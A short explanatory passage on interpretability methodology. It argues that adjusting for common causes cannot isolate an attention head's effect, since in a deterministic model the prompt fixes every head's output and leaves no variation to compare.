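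In other fields, researchers who can't intervene often adjust for common causes. The prompt is the common cause of the heads' outputs, and in a deterministic model, fixing the prompt also fixes every head's output. That leaves no variation in a head's output to compare, so ordinary text can't show what the model would have predicted for the same prompt if that head's output had been different.
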